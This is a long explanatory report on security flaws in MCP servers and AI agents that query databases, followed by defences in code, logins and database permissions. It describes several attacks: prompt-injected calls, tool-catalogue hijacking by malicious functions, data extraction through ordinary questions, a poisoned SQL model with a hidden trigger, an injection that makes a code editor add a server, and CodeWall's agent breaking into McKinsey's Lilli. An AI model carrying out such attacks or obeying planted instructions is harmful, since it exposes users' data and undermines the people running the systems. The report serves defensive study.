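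A flaw in the read-only check of Amazon's MCP server for PostgreSQL had more serious consequences. Rapid7's *CVE-2026-87911* describes how an attacker could get a command past the check and make the database start programs on the computer it ran on. The flaw affected companies that run PostgreSQL themselves. The attacker did not need a login, because they could plant the command in content that the server would process during a legitimate user's session.

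AWS (2026) fixed the check in version 1.1.7 but, like LangChain's maintainers, considers narrow database permissions the strongest control.

Hildebrand (2026), in *How to Hack "Read-Only" SQL MCP Servers Online (Fast)*, examined 19 MCP servers that were supposed to be read-only and found flaws in 18 of them, spending no more than 30 minutes on each. These 19 servers may not be typical, but developers should test a server before relying on its read-only label.

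### Servers that anyone can call

An attacker who can reach an MCP server over the network can call its functions directly with any arguments, without using a model to make the call.

Akamai found this problem in StarTree's MCP server for Apache Pinot, a database for live data. With HTTP access switched on, the server accepted calls without a login from any computer that could reach it. It checked only that a query began with `SELECT`, so a stranger could read any table. Akamai reports the maximum severity score, 10.0, and refers to a full remote takeover of the database, but the attack it describes in detail reads data.

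The missing login matters more here than the weak check, because the function is meant to run queries that its caller writes, and a stricter check would still let a stranger read the data. StarTree added a login option on 14 October 2025, two weeks after Akamai contacted it. The check remained weak, so a prompt could still lead the model to query tables that the user should not see, if the server's database account can read them.

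The server for Alibaba's database service let anyone who could reach it call the function `get_table_struct` without a login. The function searches stored descriptions of tables and returns those closest in meaning to the request, so a caller might learn the names and structures of a company's tables. This information would help an attacker prepare a SQL injection attack, although the server itself had no SQL injection flaw.

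Akamai contacted Alibaba on 17 November 2025. Eight days later Alibaba decided not to patch the server, classing the issue as "not applicable". Akamai then reported the issue to the CERT Coordination Center, which helps coordinate the disclosure of security flaws. All versions of the server are affected.

*Exposed by Design* (2026) reports that about 640 MCP servers were active on the open internet in July 2026. The study tested 414 of them and found that 38 allowed command injection, in which input becomes part of an operating system command. Many other MCP servers run on a developer's own computer and communicate only with an application there. An attacker usually cannot call such a server directly, so he has to reach it through a prompt or planted text.

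### How common the flaw is

Surveys of MCP servers have produced very different results. Oliveira and Fiser, in *Hunt Them All*, used language models to search the source code of about 19,000 projects and checked a sample of the results by hand. TrendAI's *Stars Don't Save You* matched results from that search with information from public directories. Ananto and colleagues instead ran the servers.

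| Survey | What it covered | Flaws counted | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oliveira and Fiser | 2,287 suspected flaws from about 19,000 projects | 93, confirmed by hand | 26% |
| TrendAI | 9,695 servers listed in directories | 4,982 | 211, or 4% |
| Ananto and colleagues | 273 servers that the team could run | 253, confirmed by hand | None |

Ananto and colleagues built a program that reads each function schema and works out what the arguments are for. A language model selects suitable checks from a collection of 74 and suggests the first test inputs. The program then varies these inputs within the schema for a minute per function, running the function each time. On servers written in Python, it can record which files, network addresses and database commands the function uses. On other servers, it mainly looks for functions that accept inputs they should reject.

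The program reported 508 possible flaws. The researchers removed 103 that were not real vulnerabilities and 152 duplicates, which left 253 flaws in 118 servers. In 115 cases, a function returned part of its input without making it safe to display. Another 64 allowed access to files outside the permitted folder, and 58 let an attacker insert false lines into a log. The remaining 16 included three command injections.

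The study found no SQL injection, but this is weak evidence of how common it is. The team ran the servers without outside accounts or databases, and a function that queries a database usually fails without one. Requiring servers to run this way helped reduce their number from 482 to 273. The program's check for SQL injection also worked only on Python servers, because it had to observe database commands as they ran. The program had no equivalent check for JavaScript, the other language in the study.

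The other results also depend on the method. Five other automated methods flagged between 46 and 119 of the same 273 servers, and the counts differ partly because the methods looked for different things.

Oliveira and Fiser examined source code, so they did not need working databases. SQL injection was the most common type of flaw they confirmed, but they had to filter out many false alarms. A first model flagged 17,558 possible flaws, and a second pass reduced these to just over 15,000. The researchers gave a random sample of 2,287 to another model, which kept 438. They confirmed 93 of those by hand.

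They rejected more than half of the 438 because the model had ignored the context. In some cases, it reported an SQL injection that let callers change data, even though another part of the server already allowed them to do so. By that standard, the `table_name` flaw in AnythingLLM might not have counted.

They applied the confirmed share, 4.1%, to the 19,000 projects and estimate that these contain between 600 and 1,650 exploitable flaws, most likely about 770. But 4.1% is a share of suspected flaws, not of projects. Applying it to the 15,000 suspected flaws gives about 610. The estimate also depends on how many real flaws the last model discarded, which they did not measure.

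Rushed development may be part of the cause. Among the projects with confirmed flaws, 42.6% showed signs of AI-generated code, compared with a cautious estimate of at least 20% for all projects. These signs are crude because they include emoji and decorative lines in the source code, which a person can also write.

TrendAI reported a much lower share of SQL injection partly because it counted missing logins, which Oliveira and Fiser had deliberately left out. These made up more than 2,000 of its 4,982 issues. Its results also come from the earlier automated search, so they may include many false alarms. TrendAI found SQL injection in several servers from a commercial company that sells connections to business software. Popular servers had about as many issues on average as obscure ones, and a directory's verification badge made no significant difference.

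In *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions*, Shi, Fu and colleagues (2026) collected 53 publicly reported flaws in 45 MCP servers. In 81% of them, untrusted input reached a sensitive operation such as a database query, a system command or file access. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) confirmed 24 flaws from official records, mostly command injection, access to forbidden files or remote code execution.

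SQL injection may be less prominent in these collections because most functions do not use a database. Shi and colleagues also examined 1,856 functions from 100 popular servers, and only 7% of the functions gave access to one.

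## Misused, vulnerable and compromised functions compared

Suppose a customer's chat with a shop contains other people's delivery addresses. The log shows that the application called `lookup_order`, but the developer can't tell from this what to repair. The function may have worked as intended for the wrong person, its code may have mishandled the order number, or an attacker may have replaced the function with their own version.

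An attacker who injects a call influences only the input to a function that the developer still controls. If the attacker compromises the function itself, they decide what it does, so even a customer's honest question can trigger harm.

The route matters as well. Some attackers get the model to make the call. Others send a request straight to the function, as strangers could with the server for Apache Pinot. Condition and route together give six cases:

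| Function | Route | What the attacker must control | What the logs show | Who can fix it | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misused | Through the model | Text that the model reads | A valid call, often identical to an honest one | The application's developer | Check in code whether this user may see or change this record |
| Misused | Direct | A network connection to the function, and a login if it needs one | A valid call with no conversation behind it | Whoever runs the function | Require a login and check the caller's rights |
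| Vulnerable | Through the model | Text that the model copies into an argument | An argument that contains SQL, and a query with an unusual structure | The function's author, after which users must update | Parameterised queries, and lists of permitted table and column names |
| Vulnerable | Direct | A network connection to the function, and a login if it needs one | Odd inputs and often a run of database errors | The function's author; whoever runs it can block access meanwhile | The same, plus a login |
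| Compromised | Through the model | The function's code, description or schema | A normal-looking call to an installed function | Whoever installed it; a directory can also delist it | Remove it and change every password it could read |
| Compromised | Direct | Code that runs when the application starts the function's server | A new program or an outgoing connection, perhaps with no function call | Whoever installed it | The same, plus isolation from other programs and data |

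Using a model that resists prompt injection does not stop attacks by the direct route, which involves no model. It may not stop attacks through the model either, because the harmful request can be an ordinary question.

### A valid order number from the wrong customer

Customer 17 has logged in and asks about order A1043, which belongs to customer 52. The application, again a confused deputy, gives him customer 52's address. If the shop numbers its orders in sequence, he can ask about A1044 next.

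He has injected neither SQL nor a prompt, so the parameterised query does not stop him. The model has answered a normal question, and it has no information about who owns the order. The developer can close the gap by adding a condition to the query:

```sql
SELECT status, total, address FROM orders
WHERE order_id = ? AND customer_id = ?
```

The application must take `customer_id` from the login, not from the model, because an attacker can persuade the model to ignore such a condition, as happened on the test job site in 2023.

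The shop could not detect the misuse from a log that records only function names and arguments. It would have to record who was logged in and compare that person with the owner of each order.

Sometimes a whole function is off limits to the user, not just one record. AppSec Labs' *The Chatbot That Called Our Admin API* describes the security firm's test of an unnamed client's customer support chatbot. The model could write its own requests to the company's internal systems. In one message, a tester asked for his account details and the full list of users. The model wrote two requests, one to an address meant for administrators, and the server answered both. The model also tried to fetch data from the payments system when the tester gave it an internal address.

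The server evidently treated every request from the chatbot as legitimate. AppSec Labs also imagines an attacker gaining full control of the client's cloud systems, but the tests it describes exposed other users' data without gaining that control.

### Copying a data source through permitted questions

An authorized user can also use a function for a purpose the developer did not intend. *Extracting Knowledge from Tools in LLM Agents*, published in August 2026, describes ToolSiphon, an attack in which the attacker copies the data behind a function by asking the agent ordinary questions. The attacker sees only the final answers. He might copy a rival's collection of medical guidelines or market research to build a competing service.

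Two things get in his way. The agent may answer from a different function, and the model may shorten a detailed question to a vague argument such as "headache", which keeps returning the same records. ToolSiphon deals with the choice of function by looking for phrases that set the target apart from its competitors:

```
score of a phrase = similarity to the target's description
                    − highest similarity to any phrase from a competing description
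```

It uses the five best phrases in its questions. To keep the arguments specific, it copies names, identifiers and other details from earlier answers into the next question, because the model tends to pass these on unchanged. When the answers no longer contain new details, it moves to another part of the data.

The researchers built agents with ten functions each and tried to copy six collections of 200 records, using 200 questions per collection. ToolSiphon recovered 74.3% of the records on average when the attacker had rough descriptions of the other functions, and 66.3% without them. The strongest older attack recovered 47.0% and 42.2% in the same two conditions. ToolSiphon recovered 82% of the records in a health collection and 59% of those in a database of marketing emails.

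Ordinary use also exposes much of the data. On the health collection, 200 questions from a medical exam recovered 41% of the records, and 1,000 recovered 53%. Deliberate extraction is therefore faster and more thorough than ordinary use, but any single question may look like an ordinary one. A filter for suspicious words reduced recovery of the emails only from 59% to 58%, while a rule in the system prompt reduced it to 42%.

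The researchers also gave each record one of three membership levels and had the function's code check the user's account before returning anything. ToolSiphon then recovered no records above the attacker's level, but it still recovered 68.6% of those he was allowed to see. An ownership check would therefore protect the shop's orders almost completely, since each customer may see only his own, but it would not protect a product guide that every customer may read.

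The test collections were small, with one question for every record. Coverage fell when the collections grew to 700 and 1,000 records but the number of questions stayed the same. It also fell, from 82% to 25% on the health collection, when the agent had two other functions with the same purpose but different records. Copying a large table this way would take many questions, and a limit on questions per account would slow the attacker.

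The share of functions that lack such checks is uncertain. A language model read the documentation of 4,626 functions that return data and found no mention of restrictions by user, role or record in 56.2%. Of 735 official plugins for Dify, a platform for building agents, 76.2% had no such check in their code. Some of these functions may query a system that does its own checking, so the true share without protection is probably lower.

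### Lilli: a vulnerable function reached without the model

In March 2026, CodeWall, a startup that sells automated security testing, announced that its AI agent had broken into Lilli, the internal AI platform of the consulting firm McKinsey. According to CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform*, the agent started with only a domain name. It found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints (addresses where a program accepts requests), 22 of which required no login.

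One of the 22 saved users' searches in a database. Its programmer had parameterised the values but pasted the names of the JSON fields into the SQL. CodeWall has not published the code, but the same mistake in the shop's website might look like this:

```python
columns = ", ".join(data.keys())
marks = ", ".join("?" for _ in data)
query = "INSERT INTO searches (" + columns + ") VALUES (" + marks + ")"
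cursor.execute(query, list(data.values()))
```

For a search by customer 17, `data` contains the fields `customer_id` and `text`, and the query is harmless. The shop's web page always sends these two names, so a programmer may forget that a visitor can write a request with different ones. A field name that contains SQL then becomes part of the query. The Doris server had a similar flaw in how it handled a database name.

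At McKinsey, the database's error messages repeated the field names, which revealed the flaw. CodeWall says its agent used the errors to refine its input over 15 attempts, until the database returned real data. ZAP, a widely used website scanner, had not found the flaw. CodeWall's founder told The Stack, a technology news site, that the attack took two hours and cost $20 in model usage.

CodeWall reports that the database held 46.5 million chat messages, 728,000 files and 57,000 user accounts, and that the agent could read and write to it. CodeWall notified McKinsey on 1 March, and McKinsey closed the open endpoints the next day. McKinsey's *Statement on strengthening safeguards within the Lilli tool* (2026), issued on 11 March, confirms the vulnerability and says the company fixed it within hours. An investigation with an outside forensics firm found no evidence that the researcher or any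 other unauthorised person had accessed client data.

The security analyst Edward Kiledjian considers the flaw credible but the claims about its scope unproven. He points out in *CodeWall says it hacked McKinsey’s AI platform* (2026) that CodeWall published no screenshots or technical proof, and that its account mixes up what the agent could have reached, what it read and what it copied. The large figures may be row counts. FStech's *McKinsey working to fix flaws in AI system after hack* describes access to document names, a narrower claim than access to the documents themselves.

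CodeWall's and McKinsey's accounts do not necessarily conflict, because CodeWall describes reading employee identifiers and search histories, while McKinsey's denial concerns client data. But consultants presumably discuss clients in their chats, so an attacker who read many of the messages would very likely have seen client data.

Kiledjian also doubts that CodeWall had permission. McKinsey invites security researchers to report flaws, but he found no confirmation that this invitation covered Lilli's live database. CodeWall's founder told The Stack that he considered the invitation explicit authorisation, and that McKinsey's team had read and amended his article before publication.

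The attacker used an AI agent, but Lilli's own model played no part in the break-in. Nothing in CodeWall's account suggests that the model ever called the faulty endpoint. Testing Lilli only by typing prompts into its chat box would probably have missed the flaw. The security company Promptfoo advises developers to look for code that uses field names or sort parameters as part of a query, and for routes that bypass the login.

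### Functions that the attacker supplies

An attacker can publish his own function instead of looking for a flaw in someone else's. *From Allies to Adversaries* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, December 2024) studied this before MCP servers were common. It presented ToolCommander, an attack on applications that choose from a large catalogue of functions. In these applications, a search program called a retriever picks the functions that best match the user's question and passes only their schemas to the model.

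The attacker's function works only if the retriever picks it, the model calls it, and its result changes what the model does next. If the attacker has a copy of the retriever, he can use a program to optimise a string to match likely questions, then add it to the function's description. Otherwise, he fills the description with those questions themselves.

The attacker first uses functions that record users' questions, then draws on those questions to write better-targeted functions. These report that other functions have failed or give the model instructions to call a particular function. A company could use the attack to divert business from a competitor.

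Wang and colleagues tested the attack on a catalogue of more than 16,000 functions, with questions about YouTube, email and shares. The attacker's functions captured at most 91.67% of new questions, with GPT-4o mini and one of the two retrievers. With the same model and a retriever made for this catalogue, they captured between 42% and 56%. With Qwen2, a small open model, they captured between 14% and 39% across both retrievers.

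The study reports success rates of up to 100% for the sabotage stage, but counts only cases in which the model had already called the attacker's function. The attack was much weaker when the attacker had no copy of the retriever, which then picked his functions for only 5% to 26% of new questions. He also had to publish many functions, one for each question in his starting set, and an inspector might notice the optimised strings.

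*Les Dissonances* (Li, Liao and Cui, April 2025) describes malicious functions that are harder to recognise because they do useful work. The attacker designs each one to be called alongside a popular function. For example, a financial news function needs a company's stock ticker, so the attacker offers a function that converts company names to tickers. The model calls the attacker's function just before the news function, even when it already knows the ticker.

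Another of their functions is described as a checker for SQL injection attacks. In the shop, the model might send every query to this checker before calling `run_report`. The attacker would see the queries and could change them. If the checker's schema also included a parameter for the results of earlier calls, supposedly as context, the model might supply customers' addresses. Li and colleagues call stealing such data "harvesting" and altering inputs or results "polluting".

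They built a program that writes a suitable companion for any given function and tests the attack on a live agent. They tried it on 66 functions from the public collections of LangChain and LlamaIndex:

| Attack | Functions affected, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| The model calls the attacker's function before or after the real one | 50 (75%) |
| The attacker's function receives data from the real function's context | 48 (72%) |
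| The attacker's function alters the real function's input or result | 45 (68%) |

A function counted as affected if the attack succeeded in at least one of five attempts, so these percentages are not the chance that any one attempt works. Each test also began with the attacker's function already installed, so the study doesn't measure how many developers would install one.

Most of the 66 functions that Li and colleagues describe as vulnerable may have no fault in their code. The hostile code is in the companion, and the developer of the financial news function could do little about it.

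Four existing defences had little effect in a test with ten of the functions. The model called the attacker's function first in 78% of attempts with no defence, and in 60% to 77% with one. Two of the defences look for or guard against instructions in a function's results, but the results in this test contained only plausible data. The most effective defence removed functions that seemed unnecessary for the user's question, but sometimes it removed the legitimate one too.

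An attacker also needs somewhere to publish a malicious server. *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* reports that the security company OX Security submitted a malicious test server to 11 directories of MCP servers, and nine accepted it. Once a developer installs such a server on his own computer, the attacker may not need a function call, because a malicious local server can run any code "by virtue of being run", according to Model Context Protocol's *Security Policy*. If the shop's developer has stored the database password where the server can read it, the server can query the database on its own without leaving an entry in the chatbot's log.

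An attacker can also compromise the model. In ToxicSQL, an attack presented in 2025, the attacker adds poisoned examples to the training data of a model that writes SQL. The model behaves normally until a question contains a certain word or character, and then it writes a harmful query. The shop's `run_report` would execute that query as designed. The developer would have to replace the model or restrict the database account's permissions, since rewriting the prompt or inspecting the function would not solve the problem.

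### OX Security and Anthropic on who must fix a flaw

It is not always clear who should fix a flaw. In April 2026, OX Security accused Anthropic of leaving a critical flaw in the official software for building MCP applications. Anthropic replied that the software was working as expected.

The argument is about how an application starts an MCP server on the same computer. The two programs then communicate through standard input and output, or stdio, the basic text channels between programs. The application supplies the command that starts the server:

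```python
server = StdioServerParameters(command="python", args=["shop_server.py"])
```

This is safe because the developer has written the command. But some applications let users add their own servers through a settings page and copy the user's text into `command`, which lets a user run any command. The software reports an error when no MCP server starts, but by then the command has already run.

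OX Security found this pattern in many products. It ran commands on six live platforms and obtained ten CVE entries, only three of which it listed as patched. LangFlow, a tool for building AI applications, had at least 915 installations on the public internet, and an attacker could take one over without logging in. OX Security estimates that up to 200,000 installations are exposed in total and that the affected software has been downloaded more than 150 million times.

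OX Security argued that Anthropic should have fixed the cause in one place. The company suggested that developers list the permitted commands in advance, or set an option with "unsafe" in its name before the software accepts any others. The researchers said in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector* that "developers are not security engineers" and that tens of thousands of them could not be expected to find the problem on their own.

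Anthropic replied, as quoted by ITPro, "We do not consider this a valid security vulnerability", on the grounds that the user has to approve the change to the file that lists the servers. According to OX Security, Anthropic also considers the design a secure default and holds developers responsible for checking inputs. Anthropic later updated its guidance to recommend caution with stdio. LangChain, whose software passes the command on in the same way, also called this expected behaviour.

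There are good reasons for this position. The `command` parameter exists to start a program, and the software cannot distinguish the developer's text from a stranger's. The project's security policy states that stdio is not a sandbox and that developers who want isolation must provide it. Cantina, another security company, notes that the project's guidance already treats installing a local server as a risk that calls for the user's consent and a sandbox. SecurityWeek's *‘By Design’ Flaw in MCP Could Enable Widespread AI Supply Chain Attacks* points out that GitHub's installation withstood OX Security's tests, so developers can secure an installation.

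Anthropic's point about approval applies to a code editor on the user's own computer, but not to LangFlow, where a stranger could submit the command over the internet without anyone's approval. However, the download figure is a poor measure of risk, because an application is exposed only if an untrusted person can influence the command.

A list of permitted commands may also protect less than it seems to. Flowise, another tool for building AI applications, allowed only certain programs and removed special characters. OX Security bypassed these restrictions in one step, because one of the permitted programs could start others. To prevent this, a list would have to specify the arguments as well as the program's name, and an application that lets users add their own servers could not work that way.

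The most convincing part of OX Security's case is the number of experienced teams that made the same mistake. By the definitions used here, their applications were vulnerable, and each team had to fix its own. Even so, a warning in the shared software would probably have prevented some of these flaws. Databases have long run whatever SQL they receive, and programmers still get the blame for SQL injection. But database makers at least gave them parameterised queries.

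Responsibility for MCP has also become harder to assign. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic donated the protocol to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation in December 2025, four months before the dispute. Anthropic's refusal still mattered, but by then MCP was a shared standard that OpenAI and Google had also adopted.

### Attacks that cross the categories

In one of OX Security's cases, an injected call leads to a compromised function. The code editor Windsurf keeps its list of MCP servers in a file that its agent can edit. In the demonstrated attack, a developer copies a harmless-looking prompt from a website. When Windsurf opens the site, it receives different text containing an instruction to add a server to the file. The agent makes the change without showing it to the developer, and the new server's command runs immediately.

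The file-editing function worked as intended, so at that point it was a misused function. A moment later, the editor had a server the attacker had chosen. Anthropic's argument about user approval fails here because OX Security found that Windsurf did not ask for approval. It was the only editor tested where the attack needed none, although the developer still had to copy the prompt.

Lilli could also have been compromised through its system prompts. They were in the same database as the chats, so an attacker who could write to the database could have changed the model's instructions for every employee. CodeWall does not report having done this. It warns that such a change would leave no trace in the logs, but Kiledjian objects that this depends on whether the company records changes to its database.

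The shop would run the same risk if its developer stored the function schemas in a table so that he could edit them easily. A customer who got the model to call `run_report` could then rewrite the description of `lookup_order`:

```sql
UPDATE functions SET description = '...' WHERE name = 'lookup_order';
```

From then on, the application would send the attacker's text to the model in every customer's chat. Only the first call would look suspicious in the log. Even if the developer found that call and removed `run_report`, the attack would continue until he restored the original description.

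A compromised function can also lead the model to misuse a sound one. If the fake SQL checker returns an altered query, the model passes it to `run_report`, and the database's log shows only that the shop's own function ran it. The developer would have to look at the earlier call to the checker to find the cause.

People can disagree about whether a function is misused or vulnerable. AnythingLLM's `sql-query`, for example, ran any SQL even though its description allowed only read-only queries. One could call it misused, because the code did what its author wrote, or vulnerable, because the code did not enforce the rule in its description. Either way, the fix is to make the code or the database account reject the queries that the description forbids.

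## Defences in the function and the database

A rule in a function's description works only while the model follows it. If the shop's developer puts the same rule into the function's code or the database's permissions, even an attacker who completely misleads the model can't get past it. Enforcing rules there takes more work and makes the chatbot less flexible, so the developer needs to know which attacks each change stops.

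### Replacing `run_report`

OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* describes applications that can do damage because they have more functions, permissions or freedom to act without approval than their task requires. It advises developers to write functions for specific jobs and avoid open-ended ones, such as a function that runs any shell command. Coalition for Secure AI's *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026), a white paper from an industry group, applies this to databases and says a function should execute a prepared statement rather than arbitrary SQL.

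Suppose the shop's logs show that honest customers use `run_report` mainly to list their own orders. The developer deletes it and writes a narrower function:

```python
SORT_COLUMNS = {"date": "ordered_on", "total": "total"}

def list_orders(customer_id, sort_by):
    column = SORT_COLUMNS[sort_by]
    query = ("SELECT order_id, status, total FROM orders "
             "WHERE customer_id = ? ORDER BY " + column)
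    return database.run(query, (customer_id,))
```

The customer number goes into a placeholder. Because a placeholder cannot hold a column name, the function looks the name up in the developer's list and raises an error if it is not there. The developer also restores the parameterised query in `lookup_order`, which a colleague had replaced in a hurry.

A customer can no longer get everyone's email address, because no function reads the `customers` table. He cannot delete a table, and an order number containing SQL matches no order. These attacks fail even if he knows both function schemas and the model does whatever he asks. But he can still ask about somebody else's order. He can also claim to be customer 52 and ask for that customer's orders, and `list_orders` makes this easier because it takes the customer number as a parameter.

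Some database vendors now recommend narrow functions too. Google's MCP Toolbox includes a ready-made function that runs any SQL, but Google says such functions are typically safe only while a developer is supervising. For finished applications, it tells developers to define their own functions with prepared statements.

Microsoft's *Introducing SQL MCP Server* (April 2026) presents a server that gives agents access to data without showing them the database schema. An administrator describes the data under names they choose and decides which fields each role may use. The server deliberately does not accept SQL written by a model. Microsoft says this is partly for accuracy, because models are most likely to make subtle mistakes in complex queries. In March, Microsoft (2026) had called model-written SQL "the SQL injection of the agentic age". Agents instead use five general functions for creating,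 reading, updating and deleting data, and the server's own code builds the SQL. An agent can therefore ask more varied questions than with `list_orders`, but this design depends on the administrator setting the roles correctly.

### Taking the customer's identity from the login

The application already has a record of who is logged in, so the model does not need to supply a customer number. The developer removes `customer_id` from the function schema and takes the value from the login session:

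```python
def handle_call(name, arguments, session):
    if name == "lookup_order":
        return lookup_order(arguments["order_id"], session.customer_id)
    if name == "list_orders":
        return list_orders(session.customer_id, arguments["sort_by"])
    raise ValueError("unknown function")
```

He also adds a condition on `customer_id` to the query in `lookup_order`. Customer 17 now gets his own orders even if he claims to be customer 52. If he asks about customer 52's order, the database finds no matching row. The code ignores any customer number the model adds to the call.

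Google's Toolbox can do the same without custom code. According to Genkit's *MCP Toolbox for Databases*, a developer can bind a function's input to a value in the user's login token, a signed record that the login service issues. Supabase applies the idea to whole projects. If a developer limits the Supabase server to one project, a setting in Supabase's software package also removes the project number from the function schemas.

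The login also determines what a person may do. The shop's `refund_order` function is for staff, so its code checks the caller's role:

```python
def refund_order(order_id, session):
    if session.role != "staff":
        raise PermissionError("staff only")
    ...
```

A former employee who describes this function in the chat now gets an error, even if the model tries to call it. The check is inside the function so that it also applies to requests from other applications. Under this principle, which OWASP calls complete mediation, the system behind the function checks every request, and the model never decides whether an action is allowed.

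The role alone is not enough for a refund. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, guidance that the US National Security Agency issued in May 2026, recommends checking each input against its schema, the expected range and the context in which the function will use it. At the shop, for example, a valid order number may refer to an order that has already been refunded.

If the functions run on a separate MCP server, the user's identity has to reach that server safely. OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Secure MCP Server Development*, which Cyber Compliance Watch dates to February 2026, covers this case. According to the summary in Bastion's *OWASP MCP Security Guide*, the server should exchange the user's login token for a short-lived one instead of forwarding it to other services. The new token carries the user's context but has limited permissions and keeps the server's own identity. If the server forwards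 the login token, nobody can tell from the receiving service's logs whether the user or the server made a request, and an attacker may trick the server into misusing the user's rights. Bastion, which sells security services, notes that many MCP servers still use fixed keys and that token exchange takes considerable work to set up.

None of this stops a customer from copying a product guide that every customer may read, one question at a time.

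### Restricting the database account

So far both functions still use an account that can read and change every row, so one careless function could expose everything. OWASP gives the example of an agent that recommends purchases, which might need only read access to a table of products. The shop's developer creates an account for the chatbot along the same lines, here in PostgreSQL:

```sql
CREATE ROLE shop_chat LOGIN;
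GRANT SELECT ON orders TO shop_chat;

ALTER TABLE orders ENABLE ROW LEVEL SECURITY;
CREATE POLICY own_orders ON orders TO shop_chat
  USING (customer_id = current_setting('shop.customer_id')::integer);
```

The `GRANT` command lets the account read `orders` but none of the shop's other tables. The last command sets a row-level security policy, which adds a condition to every query this account runs on `orders`. Before each query, the application sets `shop.customer_id` to the logged-in customer's number. The setting lasts for one transaction, so it cannot carry over to the next customer who uses the same connection. If the application does not set it, the query fails and returns nothing.

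If the colleague pastes `order_id` into the query again and leaves out the condition on the customer, the input `A1042' OR '1'='1` now returns only the customer's own orders. An injected command that sets every total to zero fails because the account has no write permission.

But any PostgreSQL account can change a setting like `shop.customer_id`, so an attacker who can inject SQL may be able to change the number to 52 and read that customer's orders. A malicious MCP server that has found the account's password can do this for every customer in turn, although it cannot read the `customers` table. Row-level security limits the damage from an ordinary mistake, but the developer still needs parameterised queries. The developer also must not let the chatbot connect as the table's owner, because PostgreSQL exempts owners from these policies by default.

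Other vendors pass the user's identity to the database for the same reason. *Database Session Identity and Role Propagation* describes how Oracle's MCP server adds the logged-in user's details to the database session, where a developer can use them to filter rows. The database's audit records can then include the user's name, which the shop's log of function calls lacks. Oracle A-Team's *End to End Identity Propagation for Oracle Database Tools MCP Server* contrasts this with the common practice of connecting every user through one shared database account.

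The server from Actian, another database vendor, runs each query as the logged-in user by default once the administrator has set up logins. Snowflake announced in July that administrators can restrict which database roles an MCP application may request (*External OAuth and configurable scopes for MCP servers*, 2026).

Supabase leaves more to its customers. Its read-only mode runs SQL through a PostgreSQL user without write permission and disables the other functions that change anything. Supabase recommends this mode, and its dashboard generates a web address that turns it on. But the short address in the setup example connects to a server that can write and has access to all of the developer's organisation's projects. Read-only mode would have blocked the 2025 demonstration that used a planted support ticket, but Willison considered the remaining risk enormous.

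### The employees' assistant

Checking the login does little against a planted support ticket, because the employee who asks for a summary is allowed to look up any customer. The developer has to restrict the assistant to its task. To summarise tickets, it needs only `list_tickets()` and a database account that can read the `tickets` table. If it has neither `run_report` nor access to `customers`, the attack fails when the model tries to fetch the email addresses. TrendAI's agent could not have encrypted every customer's email address if it had only been able to write through a function that sets a ticket's priority.

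Employees may also want the assistant to answer tickets. The developer could add `reply_to_ticket(text)` and take the ticket number from the ticket the employee has open. However, `list_tickets` has put other customers' messages into the same context, and some will contain addresses or phone numbers. An instruction in the open ticket could make the model copy these into the reply. To prevent this, the developer could give the model one ticket at a time, but then it could not compare tickets or summarise the day's complaints. Alternatively, an employee could read each reply before the application sends it.

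A planted ticket can also make the model write a false summary, for example that there are no urgent complaints. In 2023 a planted job posting had a similar effect. Database permissions cannot prevent such attacks, because the assistant reads only data it is allowed to read and runs no harmful query.

### When users need free-form SQL

A data analyst who asks new questions every day cannot work with two fixed functions. Google Cloud offers a function for its BigQuery data warehouse that runs any query, including commands that create tables and delete rows. The function's description in Google Cloud's *MCP Tools Reference* recommends using the read-only version if possible. If that is the only restriction, an attacker just has to persuade the model to ignore it. The administrator can still prevent changes to the warehouse by removing the account's permission to write.

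HeimdaLLM's *Safely executing LLM-generated SQL*, the documentation of an open-source query checker, compares several ways to run SQL from a model:

| Method | Can a query change shared data? | Can it return other people's rows? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only account | No | Yes | Very little |
| Account limited to certain tables and columns | No | Yes, in the permitted tables | Some tables become unavailable |
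| Row-level security | Yes, if the account has permission | No | Rules for every table, and not all databases offer it |
| A separate copy of each user's data | No, only the copy | No | Building and updating the copies |
| Parsing each query | No | No | Covering every feature of the database's version of SQL |

The documentation recommends only the last two, because they could in theory solve the whole problem. It rejects row-level security because that does not stop a user from deleting or altering tables. But a read-only account does stop this, and a developer can easily use both, so the rejection seems too harsh. It also favours the method HeimdaLLM itself uses. A parser can also refuse functions that keep the database busy, such as one that makes it wait for days. With the other methods, the developer would need a separate limit on how long a query may run.

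A parser breaks the query into its command type, tables, columns, functions and conditions. The checker compares these with an allow-list and rejects the query if any of them isn't on it. For the shop, the list might contain `SELECT`, the `orders` table, five of its columns, and the `COUNT` and `SUM` functions.

An allow-list is stricter than a search for forbidden words, the method that failed in Neuron and ProxySQL, because it also blocks dangerous commands that its author has never heard of. The parser can still misread unusual syntax, and according to HeimdaLLM's documentation, determined attackers can be expected to find such errors. A read-only database account behind the checker would limit the damage from many of these errors. *Oops!... I Parsed It Again* (Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz, 2026) showed that a checker and a function may parse the same call differently, so the application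 must run exactly the call that it checked.

The application can also rewrite the query to cover only the user's own rows. If customer 17 asks how much he has spent, the model might leave out the condition on the customer:

```sql
-- The model writes:
SELECT SUM(total) FROM orders;

-- The database receives:
SELECT SUM(total)
FROM (SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 17) AS orders;
```

The database runs the inner query first and does the sum on the result. If the customer claims to be customer 52, the model may write a query for customer 52's orders. The inner query has already removed those rows, so the model's query finds none.

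The rewriting program needs a list of every table with personal data and the condition that applies to each. If the developer adds a `returns` table and forgets to list it, customers could read each other's returns. A checker that rejects unknown tables would prevent this, and the developer would learn of the mistake from an error message.

### LangShield

Pedro and colleagues built checking and rewriting into LangShield, their set of defences for LangChain. It adds three hooks, which are points where LangChain passes text to the developer's code before going on. The code can return the text as it was, return a changed version or stop with an error. LangShield uses the hooks for four techniques:

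| Hook | Technique | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Before LangChain builds the prompt | Preloading | Adds the user's own data to the prompt, so that the model may not need a query |
| After the model writes the SQL | Query checking | Rejects any query that does more than read |
| After the model writes the SQL | Query rewriting | Limits sensitive tables to the user's own rows |
| Before the model reads the rows | LLM guard | Asks a second model whether the rows contain an attack |

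The team matched the techniques to the seven attacks from its test job site:

| Attack | Technique that stops it |
|---|---|
| Delete the users table | Query checking |
| Change a user's record | Query checking |
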